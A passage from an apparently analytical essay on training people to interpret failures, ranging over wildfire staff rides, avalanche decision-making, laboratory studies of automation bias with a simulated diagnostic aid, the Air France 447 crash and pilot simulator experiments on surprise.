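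The workbook's five examples suggest 27 complications that a facilitator might add, and only one, the cancellation of a fire-weather warning, is plainly good news. A player who notices this will learn to expect every change to be bad. She will usually be right in a sand table exercise, but may not be on a real fire.

NWCG argues that experienced people recognise patterns, and that games add to the patterns players can recognise without the danger of a real fire. This is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than measured performance in an exercise, and much weaker than results from real fires. Agencies could collect better evidence by scoring players' assessments of new scenarios before and after a season of games, including some scenarios in which nothing goes wrong.

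The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network (2026) describes a federal course for people who lead prescribed burns, which are fires that agencies light on purpose. The original course had no follow-up. The redesigned one added a survey and a recommendation to contact trainees about how they were using what they had learned. A survey records what trainees think of their training, but someone would still have to watch them at a burn to see whether they apply it.

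### A staff ride to South Canyon

In a staff ride, people visit the site of a past accident or battle and work through the decisions where they were made. Armies have used the method for more than a century. NWCG's *Wildland Fire Staff Ride Guide* (2023) divides it into study beforehand, a visit in groups of six to twelve, and a final discussion.

Participants receive maps, reports and accounts of the fire at least a month ahead. At South Canyon they then walk between stops, called stands, and play a tactical decision game at most of them. The games in NWCG's *South Canyon Fire* (2023) run in chronological order over three days in July 1994. In the first, the participant learns on the evening of 4 July that she will take over the fire at six the next morning. The fire has grown to about 11 acres, an observer in an aircraft has reported steep ground with few escape routes, and the district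 has 38 fires. All the air tankers are going to a bigger fire nearby, which shows that following the workshop's advice to order retardant when in doubt might leave less for somebody else. Facilitators hand out the second game before the walk to the next stand, and NWCG's *South Canyon* (2023) instructs them to tell participants to arrive with their answers ready.

The fourth game is about speaking up. The participant plays an ordinary member of an elite crew clearing fireline on the west flank at two in the afternoon on 6 July. The fire is only creeping, but tall oak brush blocks her view. She overhears on the radio that a scout below her wants water drops from the helicopter, which is busy carrying the rest of her crew. Her squad leader walks past with a few encouraging words. She has to decide what worries her and what to say to him.

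Rehearsing the actual words for speaking up may matter. Weick cites linguists who studied cockpit conversations before two air disasters, including Tenerife. They found that copilots hedged their suggestions more than captains did, and that other crew members were less likely to follow up hedged points. Putnam's workshop listed wanting to speak out but not doing so as a warning sign firefighters should watch for in themselves.

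In the fifth game, set at six minutes past four, the participant has lost radio contact, people are running, and an order for everyone to get out comes through in a broken transmission. When the Redding Hotshots, a California crew, visit before each season, they also put on full equipment and run the escape route with an eight-minute limit. At the closing dinner, each participant has a minute to share one lesson.

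Organisers of a staff ride can withhold what the people on the hill did not know at each hour, but everyone who plays the two o'clock game knows that people died on that slope two hours later. That knowledge makes it much easier to think of something to say to the squad leader, and participants may come away believing they would have spoken up. NWCG warns against hasty judgement and notes that any reconstruction is only an approximation, but participants still know the outcome. It would help to visit fires that looked the same at two o'clock and ended without incident, if organisers did not tell participants which fires had ended badly.

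NWCG calls staff rides a proven and effective tool, but the evidence it offers is mostly what participants felt. In a 2003 crew report quoted by NWCG (2022), the Redding Hotshots called the ride "a powerful and positive learning experience" and wrote that no picture could show how close 21 seconds from safety was. The timed run measures fitness and route-finding, but not when a crew would decide to run. There appears to be no controlled test of whether staff rides improve decisions, in exercises or at fires.

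### A staged accident for outdoor leaders

Wilderness first-aid courses, which many outdoor leaders take, rely heavily on staged accidents, with volunteers made up as casualties. In a typical exercise, trainees might start on a cold, wet trail. The instructor tells them that they are leading a three-day hike and that one of their party has fallen behind. They find him pale, shaky and stumbling, and he answers questions slowly.

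The volunteer may be playing a patient who is dangerously cold, has low blood sugar, or hit his head in a fall an hour ago. Only he and the instructor know which. He mentions his diabetes or his fall only if somebody asks, and the trainees have to look under his hat to find the bruise.

His condition then changes with the script and with what the trainees do. If the cause is low blood sugar, he recovers after they give him something sweet, but if it is a head injury, he gets drowsier while they wait for the sugar to work. The trainees face Weick's dilemma of enactment, because each remedy they test uses up time. One of them has to take charge, someone has to look after the rest of the party, and a junior member who notices the bruise has to interrupt a leader who has already decided that the cold is to blame. They may also have to improvise a stretcher or shelter with what is in their packs.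 In the debriefing, the instructor reveals the cause and asks what they noticed, when they settled on an explanation and what they never checked.

This design suits training in interpretation better than the fire games do, because the exercise has a right answer and the trainees learn it. An instructor can also start the exercise in exactly the same way for the next group but change the cause, or make the man merely tired and hungry. She can measure performance in the exercise by recording whether each group asked the questions that distinguish between the explanations. Better scores would still not show that leaders interpret real casualties' symptoms better months later, with nobody watching. That would take records from actual trips, and serious accidents are too rare on most trips for a single organisation to learn much from its own records.

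### The slope that does not slide

Leaders who travel on snow have plenty of real experience, but much of it misleads them. If a skier crosses a dangerous slope and it doesn't slide, she may conclude that she judged it well.

Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that a slope is dangerous. Suppose also that a dangerous slope slides on one crossing in twenty, and a safe one never does. If she crosses without trouble, the chance that the slope was dangerous falls only to about 49%, so she has learned almost nothing. If she crosses twenty dangerous slopes, she has a better than one in three chance of never setting off an avalanche (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Someone with that record will probably feel like an expert. Putnam's workshop described the same problem among firefighters, who broke a safety rule, came to no harm and became more willing to break it again.

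McCammon (2004) opens *Heuristic Traps in Recreational Avalanche Accidents* with the death of a friend, an experienced skier with avalanche training who was caught on a familiar and popular route on a day of high danger. McCammon scored 715 recreational avalanche accidents in the United States between 1972 and 2003 for seven obvious warning signs, such as recent heavy snowfall or an official warning for the region. Almost three-quarters of the accidents had at least three of these signs.

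He also looked for six social or mental cues that might make a slope feel safe, including familiar ground, a confident leader and the presence of other people. In the 484 accidents where he could determine the group's level of training, 43% of the groups included someone with formal avalanche training. These groups had faced about as many warning signs as the untrained ones. Those with the most training took greater risks on ground they knew, where they did no better than people with little or no training. The correlation between the number of cues and the number of warning signs was also strongest among the best trained, at 0.56 compared with 0.29 for people with no training.

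McCammon concluded that the victims had enough knowledge but did not know how to apply it. His data are consistent with this but can't establish it. He said that accident records show only correlations and that his conclusions were preliminary. Thorough accident reports also tend to include more cues and more warning signs, which would produce some of the correlation even if the cues had no effect.

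A larger problem is that every group in the sample had an accident. Trained skiers might turn back from nine dangerous slopes out of ten, and their accidents on the tenth could still look like everyone else's. McCammon wrote that training did not appear to make these victims less likely to have accidents, but he would have needed to count the safe trips by trained and untrained people to know that. *Rethinking the Heuristic Traps Paradigm in Avalanche Education*, a later critique, praises his work but argues that avalanche educators overlooked the limits he had stated and teach the traps too vaguely to be of much use.

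McCammon doubted that more lessons on human psychology would save lives, and wanted simple decision tools that could compete with a skier's habits. Practice could also help. An instructor could show trainees records of real slopes, some of which slid and some of which held, and have them commit to a judgement before they see the test results and what happened. A slope that held may still have been a bad risk, so the instructor has to mark the judgement against all the evidence about the snow, not only the outcome. Trainees would then get feedback that they don't get from an uneventful crossing, and would learn that some frightening slopes were sound.

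## What experiencing automation failures does to operators' checking

In a laboratory, researchers can make a machine fail at a chosen minute and record what the operator looked at. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have done this repeatedly with AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system on which Manzey and colleagues had students distinguish leaks from failed sensors. Their experiments are some of the most direct evidence on whether experiencing a failure changes how people check an automated system afterwards.

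### AutoCAMS and its diagnostic aid

Hockey and colleagues built the original simulation to study how stress affects complex work. In the Berlin experiments, when a fault occurs, a master alarm comes on and an aid called AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent) gives a diagnosis. Most versions of AFIRA also list the steps for dealing with the fault, and the most automated version carries them out once the operator confirms the diagnosis.

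The operator can't give the system her full attention, because she also has to record a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click an icon as soon as it appears, which happens once or twice a minute. The extra work makes the test more realistic. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

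The experimenters can make AFIRA fail in two ways. It can give no alarm during a fault, so an operator who looks at the system only after an alarm misses the fault. It can also raise the alarm but identify the wrong cause, so an operator who doesn't check properly orders the wrong repair.

The computer logs every reading the operator opens. The researchers measured how closely people watched the system when it was running normally by counting their clicks per minute in the two minutes before each fault. They measured how well people verified a diagnosis by listing the readings that would confirm it and calculating what share of these each person opened before ordering the repair. Neither measure shows whether people understood the readings they opened.

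### Practising with one kind of failure

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey warned all participants that a diagnostic aid might fail, but showed only some of them false diagnoses during training. According to *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), people who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned. But while the aid reported no fault, they looked at the system no more often than the others did.

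Bahner and colleagues then ran a counterpart to this experiment, using missed alarms. They trained 24 engineering students and excluded one who had not followed instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose and repair faults by hand. On another day, after a warning that AFIRA could fail, they practised with it on ten faults. AFIRA handled all ten correctly for half of the students and missed two for the others. To make sure that nobody in the second group overlooked the failures, the experimenters had them write down every fault they found. They also told them how well they had done after each 20-minute unit, so the training included feedback as well as exposure to failures.

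In the test, the students worked for 100 minutes and faced 14 faults. AFIRA handled the first nine correctly. During that time, students who had experienced missed alarms in training made about 19 clicks a minute while the system was quiet, compared with about 14 for students who had only been warned. AFIRA then missed the tenth fault. 80% of the students who had only been warned made an omission error, meaning they failed to notice the fault before the system reached an extreme state. The rate was 18.2% among those who had experienced missed alarms.

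The practice did not make the students check diagnoses more thoroughly. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened on average about 60% of the readings relevant to verifying the aid's diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students followed the false diagnosis, split almost equally between the groups.

The two experiments suggest that people learn which part of the machine fails, not just that it can fail. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Muir and Moray that distrust of one function spreads to others. They also compare it to Meyer's distinction, from research on warning systems, between acting when an alarm sounds (compliance) and relaxing when it is silent (reliance). If a system sometimes fails to sound an alarm, people have a reason to stop relaxing when it is silent, but no reason to doubt the alarms that do sound.

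The students' behaviour was also fairly sensible. During training, the aid diagnosed eight faults for the group that experienced missed alarms, and it got all eight right. These students had good evidence that they couldn't rely on it to raise an alarm, and equally good evidence that they could rely on its diagnoses. Distinguishing between the aid's functions is a form of discrimination, but it is different from distinguishing real failures from harmless oddities, because a student can know that the alarms are the weak point and still be unable to tell a leak from a dead sensor.

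There are two reasons for caution about the lack of any effect on diagnoses. First, by the time the false diagnosis came, everybody had worked through two missed alarms in the test, so the comparison was no longer between people who had met one and people who hadn't. The checking scores from the first nine faults avoid this problem. Second, the groups were small. If nine of twelve students in one group and only five of eleven in the other had followed the false diagnosis, training would have looked very useful, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (one-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.15). The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit.

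Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the automation performs. This is feasible for an aid that raises alarms and names causes, but harder for a system with dozens of functions, and impossible for faults that, as Bainbridge pointed out, nobody has thought of.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

If each kind of failure needs its own practice, trainers with limited time need to know which kind does the most damage. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared two kinds. Its participants also ran a simulated environmental control process. One group never had a decision aid. The others had an aid that was perfect for several trials, so that they came to depend on it. Then, without warning, it either stopped giving advice or gave wrong advice.

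Missing advice and wrong advice both made diagnosis slower and less accurate and increased people's workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the advice was missing, people took longer, but many still worked out the fault themselves.

This fits the idea that false diagnoses deserve most of the practice. Yet in the Berlin experiment, 80% of unpractised students failed to notice the first fault that the alarm missed, and about as many later accepted the false diagnosis. The two results are compatible because Wickens and colleagues studied missing advice, not missing alarms. An operator who expects advice and gets none has a reason to start thinking, but one whose alarm stays silent may not know anything is wrong. Trainers should therefore probably have operators practise with silent alarms and false diagnoses first, and spend less time on aids that obviously stop working.

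### The first failure on the job

When AFIRA missed another alarm at the thirteenth fault, the large gap between the groups had almost disappeared. Of the students who had only been warned, 22.2% made an omission error, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced missed alarms in training.

The percentages correspond to 8 of 10 untrained and 2 of 11 trained students at the first missed alarm, and 2 of 9 and 2 of 11 at the second. These counts leave out two or three of the 23 students, and Bahner and colleagues don't say why. Even so, the change in the untrained group is striking. The simplest explanation is that the untrained students learned from one real failure what the others had learned from two staged ones. The thirteenth fault is unlikely to have just been easier to notice, because the trained group did no better on it than on the tenth.

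This limits what the training achieved, but it did let people make their first mistake in the classroom instead of on the job. That is hardly worth a day of training when failures are frequent and do little harm, because operators will soon learn the same thing at work. But if failures are rare and a single one can kill somebody, the first one matters most, and the difference between eight in ten and two in eleven could be very valuable.

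Operators also learned the lesson quickly in AutoCAMS because the simulation soon exposed their mistakes. An oxygen level that drifts out of range is hard to overlook for long, and the alarm stays red after a wrong repair order. An overseer whose system approves loans or summarises medical records might never find out about a fault she missed, so she could go through many failures on the job without learning from them.

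### One false diagnosis, then five or twenty correct ones

Operators won't usually meet a real failure on the day after training. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, looked at what happens when the aid works correctly for a while between training and a failure. They recruited 88 engineering students, trained them for about four hours, and accepted only those who then passed a 45-minute test of diagnosing faults by hand. These students used the most automated version of AFIRA. They were all told that AFIRA was not perfect and that they should always cross-check.

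The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half the students but not for the others. It then gave each student either five correct diagnoses in a row over half an hour or twenty over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The experimenters told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, to stop them guessing when the end was near.

Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure (20.4%) accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had already encountered one (4.5%). This is the Berlin group's best evidence that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors, but it looks weaker when we separate the short sessions from the long ones.

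| Experiment | What the aid did wrong in the test | Errors among people only warned | Errors among people who had met that kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed an alarm for the first time | 8 of 10 | 2 of 11 |
| Bahner and colleagues | Missed an alarm again | 2 of 9 (who had now met one on the job) | 2 of 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Gave a wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
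| Reichenbach and colleagues | Gave a wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

After five correct diagnoses, six of the students who had not met an earlier failure made errors, compared with none of those who had. After twenty, the numbers were three and two. The difference shrank from six people to one, but this is weak evidence that the benefit of meeting a failure fades within two hours, because part of the change came from the students who hadn't met one. Fewer of them made errors after the longer run of correct diagnoses, although it should have made them more complacent. Reichenbach and colleagues had expected longer runs to produce more errors and found no significant effect.

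With 22 people in each cell, such changes may well be chance. Even the overall result is fragile. The reported p < .03 comes from a chi-squared test, but a two-sided Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives about 0.049. One more error in the group that had met a failure would have pushed this value above the usual threshold of 0.05. We can't tell from the data whether the protection lasts through twenty correct diagnoses, let alone through the thousands that a reliable system might give.

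We also don't know whether the experience made these students better at recognising wrong diagnoses or only more suspicious. Reichenbach and colleagues report how often people accepted a wrong diagnosis, but not how often they rejected a correct one, so we cannot calculate discrimination (d′). Students with no earlier failure rejected the final wrong diagnosis 79.5% of the time, and students who had met one rejected it 95.5% of the time. If, for example, the first group had also rejected 2% of correct diagnoses and the second group about 12%, d′ would be the same in both groups (about 2.9), and the improvement would be due entirely to greater suspicion.

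Students who had met a failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they took no longer to decide. This is some evidence that they had not merely become suspicious, since suspicious people might have rejected diagnoses without looking. But five percentage points is a small difference in checking to explain a fall from nine errors to two. Perhaps the failure also changed how carefully students read what they opened.

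### Looking without seeing

Five of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to show that it was wrong.

The fuller 2012 paper by Manzey and colleagues describes an earlier experiment with the same puzzle. In it, 42 students used one of three versions of an aid called AFIRA, and another 14 worked without it. The aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row and then misdiagnosed the next. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis, although 11 of those 18 had opened all the readings they needed. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid got it right.

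According to the log, students who caught the mistake spent more time than usual on each reading once the readings stopped matching the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent the same time per reading as before. The two sets of students had not differed in the earlier blocks, when the aid was right. Some students seemed to be still checking the readings but not taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

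The experiment with 88 students included a questionnaire. Right after a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the simulation stopped and asked what the aid had proposed, which readings the student had opened and what they had shown. Five students had opened all the readings but still accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, and four of them couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it had been much lower. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings compared, although he had opened both. The fifth knew what all the readings showed but followed the aid anyway, and he couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four had gaps in what they remembered.

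Three students wrongly reported a standard nitrogen flow, which is what they would have found if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. Manzey and colleagues attribute the errors to inattention. They think it unlikely that the students reinterpreted the evidence to fit the diagnosis, because they were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted it. But inattention alone doesn't explain why all three errors matched the aid's diagnosis. Klein's data-frame theory would predict this pattern, with the diagnosis serving as a frame and the students seeing, or later remembering, the reading that fit it. Because they answered the questionnaire after committing to a diagnosis, their answers can't show whether they misread the flow at the time or misremembered it later. With only three people, the pattern may also be coincidence.

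Checking seemed to matter more in the earlier experiment with missed alarms than in the two later ones. In the earlier experiment, students who caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared with 49% among those who followed it. Students in the later experiments opened more than 90% of the necessary readings on average, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the later score was stricter about which readings counted. Incomplete checking preceded about 80% of the commission errors in the earlier experiment, but only seven of 18 and six of 11 in the later two.

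Even the thorough checkers saved effort where checking was hard. Over time they stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which was reasonable. But the most complex faults also required them to intervene by carrying out a test that would settle the matter, and students with the most automated aid tended to open the readings but skip the test.

Most of these students would have passed an audit that counted the screens they opened. A better exercise would have trainees say what each reading shows before accepting the diagnosis, much as the workshop after the South Canyon fire recommended that firefighters record their predictions. That would make it harder to open a screen without taking in the reading. The Berlin group did not test whether people keep up the habit afterwards.

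These errors should be weighed against AFIRA's benefits. When it was right, students who had it diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with about 91% for those without it. Their accuracy over all 19 faults, including the one AFIRA got wrong, was still roughly 98%. Training them to ignore AFIRA would have made them worse at the job, unless the faults it got wrong were far more dangerous than the others.

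### When people don't switch to the working instrument

In AutoCAMS, a student who distrusts the aid knows where else to look. In *Training Produces Suboptimal Adaptation to Redundant Instrument Failure*, Youmans and Ohlsson (2005) tested people who also had another place to look but had practised without it.

Youmans and Ohlsson had 181 psychology undergraduates run a simulated juice factory. In each turn a student chose how much liquid to add from two tanks to a third, trying to produce as much juice as possible without overheating the mixture. The screen showed each tank's temperature in two ways, as a colour from blue to red and as a needle on a gauge. Each student practised with only one of the displays. The researchers then explained the other display, told students it gave the same information, and said they should switch to it if they had trouble.

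Halfway through each of three rounds, one display began to show the two supply tanks as cool whatever their real temperature, while the other stayed accurate. Most students ruined the juice when the faulty display was the one they had practised with, but they did about as well as people who met no fault when it was the other one. With the colour and gauge groups combined, success rates over the three rounds were 15%, 28% and 43% for students whose practised display failed, and 65%, 70% and 70% for those whose practised display kept working.

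The screen had enough information to tell which display had failed. When the two displays disagreed, either could be wrong, but if the colours showed cool liquid going into the mixture and the mixture got hotter, the colours had to be wrong. A student who noticed this could diagnose the fault without waiting for the juice to spoil.

To see whether students were working this out, Youmans and Ohlsson timed another 36 people. Someone who notices a contradiction and thinks about it should slow down, but students took about as long over the three decisions after the fault as over the three before it. Students whose colour display failed did add less from one round to the next, cutting their inputs by about one unit after the first round and about another after the second. But they were still reading the faulty display, so the smaller inputs only postponed the overheating.

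The participants had become more cautious without working out what was wrong. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that people can respond to repeated failure by changing how boldly they act rather than what they believe. Practice that only tells people they failed could easily have this result. A trainer would have to show them where the contradiction was and what it ruled out.

There are other possible explanations, however. Some students may have found the accurate display difficult to use because they had never practised with it, even if they understood that theirs had failed. With nine people in each group, a modest slowing might not have shown up in the timing data. The success rate also rose over the three rounds, so some students may have learned to switch. Even so, a backup instrument is of little use if operators never practise with it, and part of that practice should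 take place while the main instrument is wrong.

### Trust returns sooner than old habits

Trainers often ask people after a course how much they trust the system, because a questionnaire is easier to give than a test. The Berlin results suggest that the answers predict poorly what people will do.

Reichenbach and colleagues had students rate their trust in AFIRA on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. An early wrong diagnosis caused a sharp drop in trust, which was still visible after five correct diagnoses and took about 20 to make up. Students who had seen no failure trusted the aid more and more until the final wrong diagnosis, when their ratings fell slightly below where they had started.

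Students who had experienced an early failure kept opening nearly all the necessary readings for the full two hours, even as their trust recovered. This is encouraging, because an operator who trusts a good aid and still checks it properly is close to what an employer should want. But two hours in a laboratory is a short time to keep up a habit, particularly for students who have just been told always to cross-check.

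In another experiment, 45 participants trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic system for diagnosing and repairing faults. The system worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and missed faults for a third. A week later, all of the participants worked for three hours with a system that failed in both ways.

The different kinds of training had left people with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test session. The shared experience of three hours' work seems to have outweighed people's initial feelings about the system. The training may still have had a lasting effect on behaviour, since people who had trained with missed faults were very prone to follow the system when it misdiagnosed one. This agrees with the Berlin finding that practice with missed alarms doesn't protect people against false diagnoses,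 and extends it to a week after training. Overall, misdiagnosed faults led to many more errors of this kind than missed faults did, which supports giving false diagnoses a large share of the practice.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Manzey also worked on all the Berlin experiments, and in 2012 he and his colleagues wrote that trainers might consider how far practical experience of failures helps to prevent it.

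The two statements conflict less than they seem. The experiments support the review on instructions. The researchers warned every student that the aid could fail, and most explicitly told students to check. Nine out of 44 still accepted a wrong diagnosis, and eight out of ten missed a fault when the alarm stayed silent. The students who did better had received the same warnings but had also watched the aid fail. The experiments therefore measure the effect of adding experience to a warning, and that effect seems large.

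The review is right about training if "prevent" means eliminate, since some people who had experienced failures still went wrong in every condition except one, but its statement is too strong if "prevent" means reduce. Simple practice with a reliable aid probably does make people complacent, or at least does nothing to stop it. In these experiments, though, practice with an aid that fails cut errors at the first missed alarm and, less certainly, at a later false diagnosis. This is consistent with the review's own theory, which treats complacency and automation bias largely as problems of where people direct their attention, because a failure they have just experienced gives them a strong reason to direct it elsewhere.

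It is much less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. The Berlin participants were engineering students with at most a few days' experience of the system they supervised. The results on missed alarms are based on 23 of them, and those on false diagnoses are based on eleven errors. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that complacency and skill loss usually develop over months or years at work, whereas the experiments had to produce both in a few hours.

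The aids also failed far more often than most employers would tolerate. In the training with missed alarms, AFIRA missed one fault in five. In the test that followed, it missed or misdiagnosed three faults out of 14, so the students who checked it often were right to do so. Bainbridge feared that trainers who artificially raise the failure rate would destroy operators' trust in the machine. These students' trust recovered, but nobody then gave them an aid that is wrong only once in ten thousand times. Operators supervising such an aid could waste time if they checked it as much as the experiments rewarded, and nobody has shown that they would keep checking that much.

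## Unpredictable and varied simulator practice for pilots

Airline pilots spend most of a flight overseeing an autopilot. They rehearse emergencies in a simulator throughout their careers, and have practised for failures far longer than the Berlin students had. But they usually know which emergency is coming, so they practise the response without first having to work out what has gone wrong.

### Air France 447

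On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation authority, the BEA, published its final report in 2012, after search teams recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor.

The aircraft was cruising at night at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Shortly after ten past two, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot disconnected. The copilot in the right-hand seat took over and pulled the nose up far too sharply for that altitude. A stall warning sounded briefly.

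A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. A pilot who thinks the aircraft is flying dangerously fast does roughly the opposite, cutting thrust and raising the nose. Without a reliable speed reading, the crew had to use other cues, many of them misleading, to judge whether the aircraft was stalling or flying too fast.

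Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. By now the danger was real, because the climb had used up the aircraft's speed. The copilot set full thrust, as he might for a stall, but kept raising the nose. The BEA thinks he may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. It had started to shake, which pilots learned in theory classes to associate with both excessive speed and stalling. An A330, however, shakes only near a stall. A message on the screen gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, guide bars on the display, disappeared and came back, at times showing that he should raise the nose. Later he said, "I have the impression we have speed", cut the thrust and tried to extend the speedbrakes.

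Then the warning became misleading too. It went silent when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers rejected the data that triggered it. Lowering the nose, which was the right action, made the data valid again and brought the warning back. At least twice the copilot responded by wrongly raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Weick described how people in a crisis act to find out what is happening, and here the warning could lead a pilot who did so to the wrong conclusion.

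The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The ice had disrupted the speed displays for about a minute at most.

### A failure the crew had practised

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator, one six months before the accident and the other four months before. In that exercise the speed readings disagreed, but no warning messages appeared. On the real flight, messages about the loss of automatic thrust and a change in the flight controls appeared in quick succession, but there were none about the inconsistent airspeed readings. Both copilots said they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure they had practised. The BEA suggests that the difference in symptoms may explain why they didn't. In terms of data-frame theory, the copilots had learned to recognise the failure from different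 anchors than the ones present on the real flight.

Stall training had a similar weakness. The copilots had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. They had not practised at cruising altitude, where the margin between normal flight and a stall warning is much smaller.

Other crews had also dismissed the stall warning. The BEA studied earlier flights on which airspeed readings failed at cruising altitude, and almost all the crews who heard the warning considered it surprising and irrelevant. This was often reasonable, because turbulence at that height can set off a brief warning, and the aircraft stays safe as long as the pilot maintains its speed, pitch and thrust. The crew of Air France 447 needed discrimination, the ability to tell a passing warning from one that meant the aircraft was about to stall. Training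 pilots to react forcefully to every stall warning would only have lowered their response criterion.

One accident can't show that different training would have saved the aircraft. The BEA also blamed the displays, the design of the warning and the way the copilots shared their work, and it had to infer from recordings what they believed. But the accident suggests that a pilot who has practised a failure in one form may not recognise it in another, a possibility researchers can test.

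### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In an experiment published in 2013, NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, used a realistic simulator to test how 18 working Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies they had practised in training. According to the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (2015), in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?*, all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but they frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in ways they had not met before.

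The pilots evidently knew the right responses, so at least part of their difficulty was recognising when to use them. Geven said that people have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that ordinary drills omit this step.

But Casner and his colleagues compared two kinds of test and didn't compare training methods. An emergency in an unfamiliar form may be harder even for pilots who have had varied practice. The society's summary also gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much worse the pilots did. The experiment supports the criticism of predictable drills better than it supports any particular replacement.

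### Startle and surprise

Unannounced emergencies also catch pilots off guard, which people in aviation often call "startle". *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) funded by the European regulator EASA, distinguishes startle from surprise.

Startle is a reflex response to a sudden, intense stimulus, such as a bang or a flash. The person blinks and tenses up, and her heart speeds up. The reflex lasts no more than about a second and a half, but it can disrupt a complex physical task for up to ten seconds. It happens even to someone who knows the bang is coming.

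Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expects and what she perceives, that is, between her frame and the data. Silence can surprise her if she expected an alarm. Surprise usually lasts longer than startle because she has to reassess the situation and perhaps change her frame. While she does this, she has less working memory available, and her attention narrows to the most conspicuous cue, which may not be the most useful.

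The loud alarm that sounded when the autopilot disconnected may well have startled the crew of Air France 447. Surprise, unlike startle, can directly explain why they were still confused two minutes later, especially if nothing they tried gave them a better explanation of what was happening. A pilot could learn to recover quickly from loud noises without getting any better at interpreting what caused them.

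NLR concluded that training should concentrate on surprise, because surprising events are more common than startling ones and there is no evidence that startling events have worse consequences. It cites a study of 638 incident and accident reports in which Kochan, Breiter and Jentsch found that almost anything could cause surprise. Trainers therefore can't prepare pilots by working through a list of surprising events. NLR also uses the study to link surprise to worse outcomes, but the figures hardly support this, since surprise had made matters worse in 72.4% of the accidents and 70.5% of the flights that ended normally.

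### Thirty minutes of varied practice

Researchers in Delft ran the comparison that Casner's experiment lacked. Two groups of ten airline pilots practised the same kinds of failure, which were varied and unannounced for one group and predictable for the other. The researchers assigned the pilots mostly at random, but moved three to balance the groups' experience.

The simulator behaved like a light aircraft with two propellers, a type most of the pilots hardly knew. If one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other turns and rolls it towards the dead engine. The pilot can hold it straight with the rudder and the ailerons (the surfaces that control roll), but only if enough air is flowing over them. With the working engine at high power, these controls are too weak below about 80 knots. Pilots naturally add power when they are getting slow, which makes the problem worse in this situation.

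Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in total. An engine failed during six take-offs and four low passes over the runway, and the rudder failed during another four passes. Pilots in the varied group met these failures in a mixed order. The researchers told them only that something would go wrong, let them deal with it, and then explained what had happened and how to respond. The pilots then flew a second version of the same failure. The timing, the wind and the side that failed changed from run to run, and sometimes the researchers added turbulence or poor visibility. The other pilots practised one kind of failure at a time, with several exact repetitions, and always knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond.

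In the main test, every pilot took off from an unfamiliar airport in a crosswind. The right engine slowly lost power until it produced only 40%. The left engine's power dipped for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but still usable. Finally, the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised engine and rudder failures separately but never together, and they had never practised landing with them. They could land by keeping their speed up, making a steep approach with little power, or reducing the left engine's power so that the two engines pushed more evenly.

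| Main test | Varied practice | Predictable practice | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Throttle on the good engine when speed fell to 80 knots | 19% | 56% | 0.010 |
| Share of the final stage spent using the throttles to reduce the imbalance | 46% | 18% | 0.040 |
| Pilots' rating of their understanding (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.10 | 0.011 |
| Pilots' rating of their surprise (1–5) | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.019 |
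| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s (9 pilots) | 20.5 s (8 pilots) | 0.70 |
| Time to name the rudder failure | 10.9 s (5 pilots) | 24.1 s (7 pilots) | 0.15 |

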